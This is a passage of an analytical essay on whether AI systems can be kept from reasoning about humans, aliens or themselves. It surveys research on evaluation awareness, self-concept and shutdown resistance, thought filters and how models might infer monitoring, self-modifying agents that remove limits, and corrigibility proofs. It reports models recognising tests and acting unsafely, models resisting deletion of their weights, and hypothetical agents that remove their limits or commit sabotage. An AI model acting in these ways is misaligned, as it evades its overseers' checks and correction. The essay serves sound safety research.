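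A short instruction can replace many separate facts, so this count doesn't settle the matter. "Minimise the average journey time within this budget" also picks out one network, barring ties, and it reveals little about people except that they dislike long journeys. But the chosen network might run night trams past a hospital or cut a neighbourhood in two. The city could add a sentence for each such problem, but by the time it had covered everything people minded about, it would have written a fairly detailed description of the residents. Shah's argument is therefore strongest for open-ended tasks and weak for tasks that a few sentences can capture, such as proving a given theorem.

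For AI that works alongside people, however, CHAI's *Rohin Shah and Micah Carroll Publish “Collaborating with Humans Requires Understanding Them”* (2019) reports that modelling them is important. Shah and Carroll used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game that requires close coordination, to test whether AI agents that had trained only by playing against themselves could collaborate with human players. They found that even a naive model of people brought significant improvement. This supports Shah's point about lost performance, but it is also mildly encouraging for the behaviorist genie, which is allowed naive models.

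Shah also argued that if AI systems with models of humans are more useful, somebody will build them unless everyone agrees not to or one developer gets far enough ahead to stop the others. That developer's AI would have to help change the course of the world, though it could not consider how any society would react. People would have to devise the plan themselves and use the AI for some narrow power, such as a new technology. Christiano had raised a similar doubt about the genie.

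### Watching how the system thinks

When Garrabrant and Shah discussed the question again in February 2021, Garrabrant had a different main reason for avoiding human models. He thought that with some 20 years of effort, researchers might learn to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that models people for a legitimate purpose from one that does so to manipulate them. Barring an AI from thinking about people at all would therefore give overseers a limit they might be able to check.

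Shah, who was more optimistic about oversight, argued that how much an AI learns about people depends mostly on its task, and much less on whether people train it. Physics requires little knowledge of people, while marketing requires a great deal. Garrabrant answered that it also depends on what the trainers judge. If they judge only the answers to physics problems, the AI need not learn much about them, but if they also judge each step of the reasoning, it learns what kind of reasoning they like. Shah accepted this. He guessed that such feedback might multiply the AI's information about people by ten for physics, though he said he had made the number up, and would add almost nothing for marketing, where the AI would already know so much.

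Developers who want an AI with no model of people have to give up much of their chance to correct its thinking. The AI would have to learn by trial and error how to reason, in something like an evolutionary process, and might end up doing excellent physics in a way nobody could follow. Garrabrant granted that this was a danger and didn't claim to know whether it was worse than the danger of an AI that models people. He wanted researchers to work on both approaches because he wasn't satisfied with either. Shah thought an approach using human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed, and wouldn't have put resources into the alternative. But he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

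Shah and Garrabrant also disagreed less than one might expect about what a science-only AI could do. Shah cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as proof that an AI can do superhuman science without modelling anyone, but he thought a general version was unlikely. When Steven Byrnes asked what such an AI could contribute to making the world safer, the best example offered was Garrabrant's suggestion of brain-scanning technology. Shah thought a science-only AI was safer as long as it was only somewhat more intelligent than people. A vastly more intelligent one might seek more resources, study the outside world to get them, and soon know all it needed about the people there. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on this approach forever.

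A general theory of agents could also undermine the exclusion. An AI that understood how any goal-directed being behaves could apply that understanding to whoever was running its computer, even without knowing that humans exist. Garrabrant found such a theory less frightening than a model of people, but he didn't know whether a very powerful AI could do without one.

### Leaving out the aliens

Distant superintelligences should be easier to exclude from an AI's thinking than people. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* proposes that the first advanced AI should not think about aliens at all, and notes that leaving them out shouldn't disturb the rest of its world model because no aliens are visible.

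An AI that predicts a hostile superintelligence's behaviour in enough detail is in effect running one, and the simulated mind might escape the simulation. The AI might also commit mindcrime against the inhabitants of a civilisation it was modelling, or come to believe that a distant being was simulating it and controlled its surroundings. The strangest danger on Arbital's list is blackmail, in which the AI predicts that a superintelligence devoted to making paperclips would do something terrible unless the AI adopted the same goal and hid the change from its programmers. Nobody has to send this threat, because the AI produces it by modelling such a being.

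Arbital argues that the exclusion would make an AI only slightly less useful, because no known task requires an AI to think about distant superintelligences unless it is a *Sovereign*, one that acts on its own judgement instead of taking orders. That seems right for engineering and medicine but is less clear for astronomy, where a capable AI would naturally consider aliens when it tried to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of them.

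In the discussion of that entry, Christiano called the worry about simulating a hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning". He argued that an AI would be led to simulate one only if speculating about aliens were a much better way to develop powerful AI than what people were already doing. If human progress were that slow, the project would have failed for other reasons. An AI with so much computing power would probably also be thinking about how to think, so its safety would depend on whether it judged its own weaknesses correctly, a problem researchers have to solve anyway. He added that warnings that sound crazy need better support than this one had, or AI researchers will stop listening to warnings that matter.

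Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind an AI whose preferences keep it from using most of its abilities. Such a genie might use 1% of its computing power to carry out its orders and leave the rest idle. If it then used 5% to simulate an alien mind that was trying to escape, the alien would have five times as much computing power for its escape as the genie was using for its job. He agreed that he wouldn't bring this up early on with people who already had trouble taking the subject seriously.

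Yudkowsky's reply identifies a gap in Christiano's argument. Christiano expects a powerful AI to consider which thoughts are safe for it, but the designers of a limited genie have tried to discourage that kind of initiative. A limit on effort that also covered anything the genie simulated would close part of the gap. The proposal would then need a detector for thoughts about aliens that kept working even if the AI had a reason to remove it.

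### Systems trained on human text, and one that may not be

Kumar and Garrabrant hoped that researchers could make AI systems less likely to develop models of humans by choosing different training data. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggested that an AI trained in a program-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop them than one trained on human text and video. Developers have mostly used human data instead. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), ever larger datasets, typically of internet text, have driven much of the progress in AI. The public internet holds an estimated ten trillion tokens of high-quality text, and some models' training sets are approaching that size. Christiano's prediction that people wouldn't give up so much usefulness has held up well.

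A language model learns about people from their writing, some of which is about aliens and simulated worlds. Developers could probably filter out most discussion of distant superintelligences, which is much rarer than writing about human psychology. But a model that reasons well could arrive at the idea of such minds on its own, since doing so requires no experiments.

Developers now use a lot of synthetic data, which AI models or other programs generate, but this doesn't remove the human influence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods in which strong models start with datasets whose core still comes from people and produce new training examples that imitate human writing. Whatever those models have learned about people can pass into the examples.

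Problems generated by ordinary programs are closer to what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted. *ReSyn* (2026) reviews several projects that train language models on such problems by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Training on a few of these tasks can improve performance in competition mathematics. In *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct set new records on two measures of tool use after extra training on only synthetic tasks, but it had already learned from human text. Work of this kind adds a training stage without people to a system that already has a model of them.

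*ReSyn* also cites a 2025 result in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek reached the highest scores of the time in mathematics and coding by rewarding a model only for correct answers and proper formatting. In the terms of the 2021 conversation, such training loses human feedback on the reasoning without the benefit of producing an AI ignorant of people.

The most ambitious attempt to do without human data is Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning. It is run by David Silver, a former Google DeepMind researcher. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six “cofounders”* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe a "superlearner" that learns only from the consequences of its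 own actions, without pre-training or imitation. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* promises a system that discovers all knowledge "without relying on human data".

These are investors' hopes about capability, not safety. The investors also expect the system to rediscover language, which is of little use to an agent with nobody to talk to. If its training world contains other agents, it will probably learn to model minds, though not necessarily human ones. If people later talk to it or judge its work, it can start learning about them too. A superlearner would reason in ways no human had shaped from its first day, which is what worried Shah. It would have the advantage Garrabrant hoped for only as long as its developers kept people out of its world and gave it work that didn't involve them.

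## Can an AI be kept from reasoning about itself?

An AI that learned nothing about people could still learn about itself. Safety researchers worry about this because a system that recognises a safety test can behave well only during the test, and one that knows its operators can switch it off may try to stop them. Arbital's behaviorist genie would understand little about AI minds, including its own. Steven Byrnes's 2019 proposal went further and gave the system no notion of itself.

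### An oracle with no "me"

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a system that builds a detailed world model by guessing hidden parts of its data, such as everything on the internet. Nothing in the model is marked as the system itself. If the system runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from the news that an AI project uses that supercomputer, but it has no "me" to identify with the project. Byrnes argued that no amount of third-person information can produce a first-person point of view, and compared this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is".

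Operators would have a program search the world model rather than ask this system for advice. To find a cancer treatment, for example, the program would look for the most likely story in which someone discovers a cure in the next ten years. The operators would then test the treatment from that story themselves.

To manipulate people through its answers, a system has to connect the output it is producing with how people who read it will act. Byrnes thought it would be very hard to hide from the system how people react to what they read, so he tried to remove its knowledge of its own outputs. He suggested labelling some variables as knowledge of the world and others as knowledge of the system, and verifying that the two never mix. Such a system couldn't plan for its own survival, because nothing in its plans would refer to itself.

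Recent experiments support his motive. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to. In one version it meant the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and in another it meant the running process. The dialogues expressed no wishes or value judgements, but models that had learned "I am my weights" rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. They approved being shut down 74% of the time if an identical copy would carry on elsewhere, but only 18% of the time if an unrelated model would take over. What a model protects therefore seems to depend partly on what it takes itself to be. Leaving that question open may not help, since Hao and Ho argue that some idea of a self forms during training anyway.

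A commenter on Byrnes's post made a similar objection, that a system predicts the world better if it takes into account that it affects the world. Suppose the oracle's cancer cure makes the news, and the operators then ask about Alzheimer's disease. The most likely story might be that some scientists in Mexico consult their famous oracle. To complete this story, the oracle has to predict what it would say. Byrnes's remedy was to ask for a cure found by people with no access to AI oracles. The oracle then doesn't have to predict itself, but it still has a detailed third-person description of itself. If it could compare this description with a record of its own computations, it could recognise itself, so the design depends on keeping that record out of the world model.

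Other commenters doubted that a system needs self-knowledge to be dangerous. Byrnes answered that a system that only repeats whatever worked before is much easier to control than one that plans ahead. He added that planning to affect the world requires knowing how one's own computations are connected to it, and asked for an example of a catastrophe without such planning. One commenter imagined a program that only tries to set as much computer memory as possible to zero. By chance, it finds a security hole that gives it more memory, and later finds the network. It then floods the internet with junk traffic and eventually produces deadly levels of radiation. The commenter admitted that this would take a lot of luck, but warned against underestimating how lucky a powerful optimizer can be.

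Byrnes soon replaced the proposal with another, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, and later lost enthusiasm for that one too. By 2021, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he considered "self-awareness" the wrong term. He now thought the important question was whether the system ever performs a step of its computation because of the effects it expects that step to have outside the computation. A system could receive a record of its own internal activity and learn to predict parts of it, as it predicts everything else, without trying to influence anything. He admitted that the barrier is imperfect. Some people suspect they live in a simulation, and he guessed that a few of them occasionally try to influence whoever is running it.

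### The Reasoning Trap

Byrnes hoped that a system could reason superbly about the world without applying the same reasoning to itself. *The Reasoning Trap* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) argues that no general method can guarantee this. Suppose a language model has learned that safety tests often consist of increasingly sensitive requests, and that developers retrain models that fail. If it notices this pattern in a conversation, it can infer that it is probably being tested, and then that a bad answer could lead to its retraining. A doctor reasons in the same way from symptoms to a disease, and from the disease to its consequences.

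They put the argument in two propositions. The first is that a rule of inference is valid for statements about the outside world if and only if it is valid for statements about the system itself. For the second, write R(world) and R(self) for how well the system reasons about each, and Δ for a change produced by training. Then for any general-purpose improvement in reasoning,

ΔR(world) > 0 implies ΔR(self) ≥ 0,

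and R(self) strictly increases if the training improves general inference instead of adding facts about one subject. Teaching a model more medicine, for example, needn't make it any better at reasoning about itself. From these propositions they derive a corollary, that no general method can improve a language model's reasoning about the world while provably preventing any increase in its capacity to reason about itself.

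The first proposition is true but doesn't show much, because a rule can be valid in every subject without a reasoner being equally good at every subject. "If P then Q; P; therefore Q" is as valid in contract law as in chess, but many strong chess players would make poor lawyers. A reasoner also needs practice in the particular subject to find the right premises and to pick out the few useful conclusions from the many valid ones.

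So the corollary depends on the second proposition. Sahoo and colleagues defend it by pointing out that the same network processes every text, whatever the subject. But different parts of a network can handle different subjects, and training on one task can make the network worse at another. The claim that R(self) strictly increases is close to true by definition. If somebody found a way to improve a model's reasoning about everything except itself, we would say that the improvement wasn't general. Sahoo and colleagues also note that no existing training method is restricted to chosen subjects, but this doesn't show that nobody could invent one.

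The word "provably" weakens the corollary further. The corollary allows for a method that prevents most self-directed reasoning most of the time, which might be enough for a developer. Sahoo and colleagues accept that partial measures are worth trying, and compare them to making a lock harder to pick.

### What the measurements show

Reasoning and self-knowledge don't always rise together. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, up to GPT-5, and found that models of similar general ability can differ in self-knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B had almost the same rating on a popular general ranking, but DeepSeek-R1 did far better on the awareness tests. Models with higher overall awareness scores also tended to be worse at listing the facts they had used to solve a problem.

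This is evidence against a strict reading of the second proposition, though some of the tests have little to do with safety. One measures how consistently a model answers questions such as what its favourite ice cream is. A model's ability to tell when it is being tested matters more, and newer models do seem to be better at this. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of 746 conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest.

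OpenAI likewise reports that models appear to become more situationally aware as they become more capable. Better reasoning may be only part of the cause. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker believed that Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests came mostly from its alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave well. In another model, this awareness seemed to come from capability training.

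A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. *SayDo* (2026) gave models control of simulated robots in hazardous tasks and checked their visible reasoning for suspicion of a test. It found suspicion in 19% of cases where the model responded once and 6% of cases where it controlled the robot step by step. Most of the suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. In one episode, a model that suspected a test wrote that the right behaviour might be to refuse, but decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured.

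*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence on situational awareness conflicted. A model may recognise a published test because it has memorised the questions, which doesn't require understanding its own situation. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern and cites a finding that larger open models are more aware of being tested. Asking models to describe themselves is no more reliable. In *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), one open model gave three incompatible accounts of itself, depending on how the question was framed.

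With present training methods, models' awareness of their situation probably tends to grow with their abilities. That is bad news for developers who hoped it would stay low by default, but equally capable models differ in how aware they are, which suggests that developers have some influence over it.

### Recognising a thought about oneself

Sahoo and colleagues have a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on how general an improvement is. To block thoughts about itself, a system has to distinguish them from other thoughts, which requires knowing something about itself. Suppose an AI that may not think about itself reads the phrase "the program now running on the supercomputer in Mexico". To decide whether it may continue, it has to work out whether the phrase refers to itself. If it does, the AI has already had the forbidden thought by the time it recognizes it as forbidden. The detector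 for the number 333 had the same problem, because it had to do the forbidden sum to find out what to block.

A filter outside the AI avoids this problem. It could be a separate program that has information about the AI's name, maker and computer, and interrupts whenever the AI's chain of thought turns to any of them. The filter needs information about the AI, but neither program needs information about itself.

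Sahoo and colleagues reply that a monitor capable of catching subtle reasoning may become self-aware and need a monitor of its own, and so on without end. This seems too pessimistic. A filter that outputs only "allow" or "stop", stores nothing and controls nothing else could do little harm even if it became self-aware. Developers could also use several simple filters, each detecting one kind of thought.

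The practical difficulties are more serious. The AI might reason about "language models released this year" and act on the conclusion without writing that it is one of them. A filter could block all reasoning about language models, but then the AI couldn't help anyone who works with them. A concept may also stay active inside a model that doesn't write about it, where the filter can't detect it.

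Interruptions can also give the AI information. Sahoo and colleagues describe a model that notices it is unusually careful about certain topics and infers that somebody is monitoring it. If an AI's reasoning about safety tests always broke off at the same point, an AI that reasons well could guess what would have come next. It would be better for the filter to return the AI to an earlier state with no record of the interruption. Even then, the AI might notice from the clock that some problems take it unusually long.

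### Training without text about AI

Sahoo and colleagues' theorem assumes that a system already has some facts about itself, so developers could instead try to keep the AI from getting those facts. A 2023 essay, *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset*, proposed training models without documents about how models work and how developers detect misbehaviour. The essay argues that this text is not too valuable to lose, because it makes up only a tiny part of the data and developers already discard other good material for legal reasons.

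Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and for one of them they used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, including science fiction about evil machines. They replaced the removed text, 9.3% of the main training data, with repeats of other documents. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own values. The model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the one trained on filtered data chose it 31% of the time. After both models were trained further as assistants, their average scores on general ability tests were almost the same, at 0.49 and 0.48.

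Removing text about AI made the model behave better with few drawbacks, but adding text worked much better. A model trained on the ordinary data plus invented stories about well-behaved AI systems chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time. This favours teaching a model good things about AI over keeping it ignorant. But Tice and colleagues see a use for filtering out certain details, such as how developers monitor a model's chain of thought, because these could help the model work out when someone is watching.

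The main results concern the models' choices and don't show how much the filtered model knew about itself. Each model was also told at the start of the tests that it was an AI assistant, which is the kind of premise the filter was supposed to withhold. In ordinary use, a model would get that premise from its first conversation.

A cleaner test is possible with a model whose training text predates computers. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English text from before 1931. Some later facts got past their filter, and the model learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. They used old etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides to train it to converse, but also had Claude judge its answers. After this stage, an earlier, smaller version wrote in modern-style lists. Levine and colleagues tested the model's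 knowledge of later history and whether it could learn to program from examples, but not what it took itself to be. It would be interesting to know whether such a model could work out from its own conversations alone that it was a machine.

### Metareasoning needs some self-knowledge

An agent that decides how long to think can't be completely ignorant of itself. To estimate the value of a computation, it needs to know how likely the computation is to change its decision and how long it will take, and these are facts about its own abilities. Horvitz and Breese's stopping formula, for example, depends on k, the speed at which the agent's thinking improves its decision. If k is 0.1 and each second of delay reduces the agent's gain by 0.04, it should think for 9.16 seconds. But if it believes k is only 0.05, it stops after 4.46 seconds, and its net gain from thinking falls from 0.233 to 0.181,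 a loss of more than a fifth.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) tests whether language models can predict aspects of their own behaviour. The models have to estimate because they can't run themselves to check.

None of this requires an agent to know who built it or why. The intensive-care program could use the fact that its uncertainty halved every 36 seconds without knowing that it was a program. The value of a computation does depend on the agent's goals, since the agent has to compare how good different outcomes are. But it can use a scoring function without a description of that function, much as a chess program scores positions without a concept of wanting to win. Garcia's oblivious agent, which can query its scoring function but not inspect it, would work this way.

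The separation is harder to maintain in a strong reasoner, because statistics about its performance are evidence about its origins. Suppose an AI learns that it correctly answers 90% of questions about events before a certain month but only 20% of questions about later events. The obvious explanation is that its training data ended that month. If it also does better in widely used programming languages than in rare ones, it can guess that the data came from the internet.

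Designers could keep these statistics in a small controller that decides when the AI should stop thinking and never shows the AI the numbers. This would probably work for deciding how long to think, but less well for an agent that has to plan a long project, because a good plan depends on which parts the agent can do reliably. The controller could assign the unreliable parts to people, but only if it understood the project. The designers would then have moved much of the reasoning, along with the self-knowledge, into the controller.

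### The limits of self-trust

An agent that builds or approves its successors has to predict what each one will do, and performance statistics are not enough for that. If a successor reasons the way the agent does, the agent has to reason about its own reasoning. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 limits how far the agent can trust that reasoning.

Let T be the system of axioms and rules in which the agent proves things, and write □P for "T proves P". Suppose T is consistent and includes basic arithmetic. Löb's theorem is that

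if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

The theory T can prove "if T can prove P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. If T could prove this for every statement P, it could prove that 0 = 1.

Suppose the agent acts only when it has a proof that the action is safe, and is deciding whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it would try to prove that any action the successor proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. The agent would therefore have to check the successor's decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that can find proofs the agent can't.

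The agent can avoid the theorem by giving its successor a weaker system of axioms that T can prove sound, but that successor would then have to give its own successor a still weaker one. This obstacle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013, applies to agents that insist on proof. An AI could instead judge its successors by their track records, as people do when they hire someone. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and others described a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and can learn to trust its own later probabilities without contradiction.

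Whichever method it uses, an agent kept from thinking about its own reasoning is poorly placed to judge a successor that reasons the same way. A designer who wants to close off this subject would therefore do better to have people build the successors. Byrnes's oracle could still help, because researchers could describe its design in the third person and ask how scientists might improve such a machine. Some evidence suggests that this division of labour matters. When Hao and Ho gave their models control over a successor, the models tended to build it as a continuation of whatever they had learned to call "I".

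## Would an agent keep the limit if it could remove it?

An agent that can edit itself or build a successor chooses what its later versions may think about. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes an existing coding agent that may rewrite its own code and prompts. The agent cannot delete the core of its written constitution, and several models review its changes to itself. This protection lasts only as long as the reviewers can enforce it. An agent that could get past them would keep a limit only if its own goals gave it a reason to.

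The agent that ran the shop could gain 4 by simulating a customer's mind before a decision. Its designer could leave the simulation out of the agent's options, charge a fee for it, or give the agent a preference against it.

If the simulation is not among its options, the agent loses 4 on every such decision. Suppose it could restore the option by rewriting part of its code, at a one-time loss of 100. It would break even after 25 decisions and be 3,900 ahead after 1,000. If the stakes were ten times as high, each simulation would gain 40, and the agent would be ahead by the third decision.

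An agent that cares less about later gains may leave its menu unchanged. If each decision counts for a fraction γ of the one before, all future simulations together are worth 4 / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.95 this comes to 80, which is less than the agent would lose by rewriting the menu. With γ = 0.97 it comes to about 133, and the agent rewrites it. The agent doesn't value the limit itself, so it will restore the missing option once it would lose less by rewriting the menu than the simulations are worth.

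A fee of 5 can last longer if the agent counts it as a real loss. When such an agent considers building a successor that ignores the fee, it predicts that the successor will simulate customers, and it counts each simulation as a gain of 4 and a loss of 5. It therefore builds the fee into the successor, though both agents will still simulate customers and accept the fee when the stakes are high enough. An agent that only wants to avoid the fee would switch off the detector that imposes it and gain 4 per decision.

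### Whose thoughts count?

An agent with a preference against simulating customers would also tend to keep that preference. But if it objects only to running the simulations itself, it can delegate them to a separate program as easily as to a consultant. Using a program that costs 1 to run would gain the agent 3 on each decision. Delegating is no improvement if the designer was worried that a simulated person might suffer.

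The same problem arises when an agent builds a successor. If the agent doesn't regard the successor's thoughts as its own, it has no reason to pass on its preference for limited inquiry.

An agent that objects to such simulations whoever runs them has a reason, sometimes a strong one, to interfere with other people. If it counts a loss of 5 for each simulation and a research institute runs 1,000 a day, it will accept other losses of up to 5,000 a day to stop them. It might lobby for a ban or sabotage the institute's computers, and a more capable agent would be better at both.

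A narrower rule would cover only simulations that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. The agent couldn't escape this rule by hiring a consultant to run them, and it would have no reason to interfere with an institute that was running simulations anyway. However, it would have to predict how people would respond to its actions, such as whether anyone would use a faster way to simulate customers if the agent published one. An agent that isn't allowed to model people in detail would have trouble predicting this.

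### Judging a change by present goals

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an early proof that an agent won't change its utility function if it judges each change by its current one. The proof assumes that the agent edits itself only for a definite gain. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) drops that assumption and examines which kinds of agent are safe.

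In their model, every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to the maximum whatever happens on the board.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, so it types the command. An *ignorant* agent assumes it will keep choosing moves as it does now, whatever it does to itself. It sees no difference between typing the command and not typing it, and may damage itself by accident. A *realistic* agent foresees that the command would make it stop trying to win. It judges this outcome by its present goal of winning, so it doesn't type the command.

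Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes. Let π₁ be its original policy, πₜ the policy it has at step t, and h the history so far. Let Q₁ be the expected value of an action according to the original utility function. Then

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

for every history that the agent's own choices can lead to. It may rewrite itself to run faster, but by its original standard it never chooses worse actions as a result.

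The theorem assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy, knows what each change would do, and has a utility function that depends only on its actions in the world and what it perceives. The last assumption is a problem for limits on inquiry. Two policies might treat a customer identically even though one simulates the customer's mind and the other follows a crude rule. The theorem's utility function gives both policies the same value, so switching to the one that simulates counts as harmless.

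The utility function would protect the limit only if it also depended on the agent's computations. The theorem doesn't cover that case, but I see no obstacle in principle to applying the same reasoning.

 An agent that dislikes certain thoughts, and foresees that an edit would lead to them, has a reason to reject the edit.

Limits outside the utility function are less secure. Designers sometimes force an agent to explore by making it try actions it doesn't expect to be best. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent may remove this feature, because exploration lowers its expected utility. The agent has the same reason to undo a limit that leaves out a computation it needs for an inquiry it wants to make.

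A stable goal can also preserve a designer's mistakes. Suppose the designer of a medical AI wants it to avoid modelling minds but words the preference so broadly that it also rules out modelling brain tumours. A realistic agent would resist the correction, because the corrected version would model brain tumours, which the agent's current goal forbids.

### Agents that make small mistakes

No real agent chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, used the same model but let the agent's choices fall short of the best possible value by up to ε. The agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later steps by γ. At step t, its expected loss from having modified itself can be as large as

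min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) ).

The second quantity is the most that any agent could achieve from that point on. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that maximum is 10. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23 and the full 10 by step 67. The loss can grow this large because a loss of 10 at step 67 is worth less than 0.01 when discounted back to the first step, which is within the agent's initial margin of error.

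Such an agent could approve a successor that respects a limit on inquiry for 66 steps and then abandons it, even though the limit is part of the agent's own goal. Tětek and colleagues stress that this is the worst case. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and nobody corrects it. If people confirmed every ten steps that the agent was still within 0.01 of the best possible value, the bound on its shortfall would reset each time and never rise much above 0.03.

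Other imperfections do less damage. If an agent chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, inaccurate beliefs or the wrong discount rate, the ability to modify itself doesn't make its losses grow over time. For example, if its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, the loss is never more than 0.2 with the same γ. This is encouraging for epistemic exclusions, which deliberately make an agent's beliefs less accurate, because ignorance of one subject needn't make each round of self-modification worse than the last.

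### What the shutdown button teaches

Researchers have studied a similar problem with off switches. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the goal as a switch that an AI wants to preserve even if it can modify itself. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines a proposal to make an agent indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button.

If nobody presses the button, the agent receives its normal utility, U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S, which rewards shutting down, plus a correction that depends on its earlier action a:

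f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The correction makes the two cases equally good on average, so the agent has no incentive to change the chance of a press. But it also has no incentive to keep the shutdown behaviour in machines it builds.

Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery. In normal use, software that ignores the button is worth 100, and software that obeys it is worth only 99 because it takes longer to write. After a press, U_S is −1,000 if the machines keep running and 0 if they stop. The correction is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 for software that ignores the button and 99 for software that obeys it. After a press, software that ignores the button scores −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 and software that obeys it scores 0 + 99 = 99, so the agent writes the software that ignores it. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent would do so no matter how little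 it saved or how much harm followed.

A designer might try to make the shop's agent indifferent to simulating customers by adding 4 to its score whenever it decides without a simulation. It would then score 14 on average either way. But it wouldn't give up even 1 point to build the limit into a successor, because it would expect to score 14 without the limit too. The added points would also distort its other choices. It would turn down different work with a guaranteed value of 12 to make the decision about the customer, which it would score at 14 even though that decision is worth only 10 without a simulation.

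Soares and colleagues thought it better to build "a system that did not run the search" for ways round its restrictions than to restrain an agent that still has a motive to misbehave. They compared such restraints to fixing a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. By this standard, leaving a useful computation out of an agent's options is a poor design. They also warned against making an agent give absolute priority to preserving its shutdown behaviour, because it might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. An agent told to give the same priority to preserving a limit on its thoughts could do likewise.

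Nayebi (2025) has since made progress in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* by giving an agent separate goals for deferring to people, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The goals are weighted so that success at the task can't make up for a safety failure. Nayebi proved a bound on the chance of such a failure over a fixed number of rounds. The bound shrinks as the agent's errors in planning and in learning these goals get smaller. The result extends to agents that create other agents.

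A designer could similarly rank a limit on inquiry above the task. Nayebi's agent avoids paralysis because it can always wait for a person's approval, which satisfies the highest goal. An agent with a limit on its thoughts would need an equally safe move that never required a forbidden thought, such as stopping to ask for help. The proof assumes that every new agent inherits the safety goals. It doesn't show that an agent free to leave them out would choose to include them.

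Checking the new agents isn't a complete answer either, because Nayebi proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever misbehave. Somebody could build an agent that misbehaves only if a certain program eventually finishes running, and no general method can determine which programs finish. The same argument applies to an agent that starts simulating customers when the program finishes. Checking what an agent will do over a limited number of steps is much easier.

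Another approach is to remove an agent's preference for avoiding shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. In a simple game where the agents could collect more coins by extending their lives, they chose at random whether to do so. Thorstad objects that this can sacrifice any amount of performance. A more basic problem for limits on inquiry is that an agent trained in the same way to have no preference between knowing and not knowing would have no motive to remove a limit, but would still look at what the limit was meant to keep from it about half the time.

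### A block of unknown origin

An AI might also remove a limit because it distrusts whoever put it there. A forum post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, imagines an AI with a narrow task that is slightly more intelligent than its makers, who have blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI reads Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, in which hackers hunt an opponent whose messages are delayed, suggesting that they may come from outside Earth. It then starts to wonder who its own makers really are.

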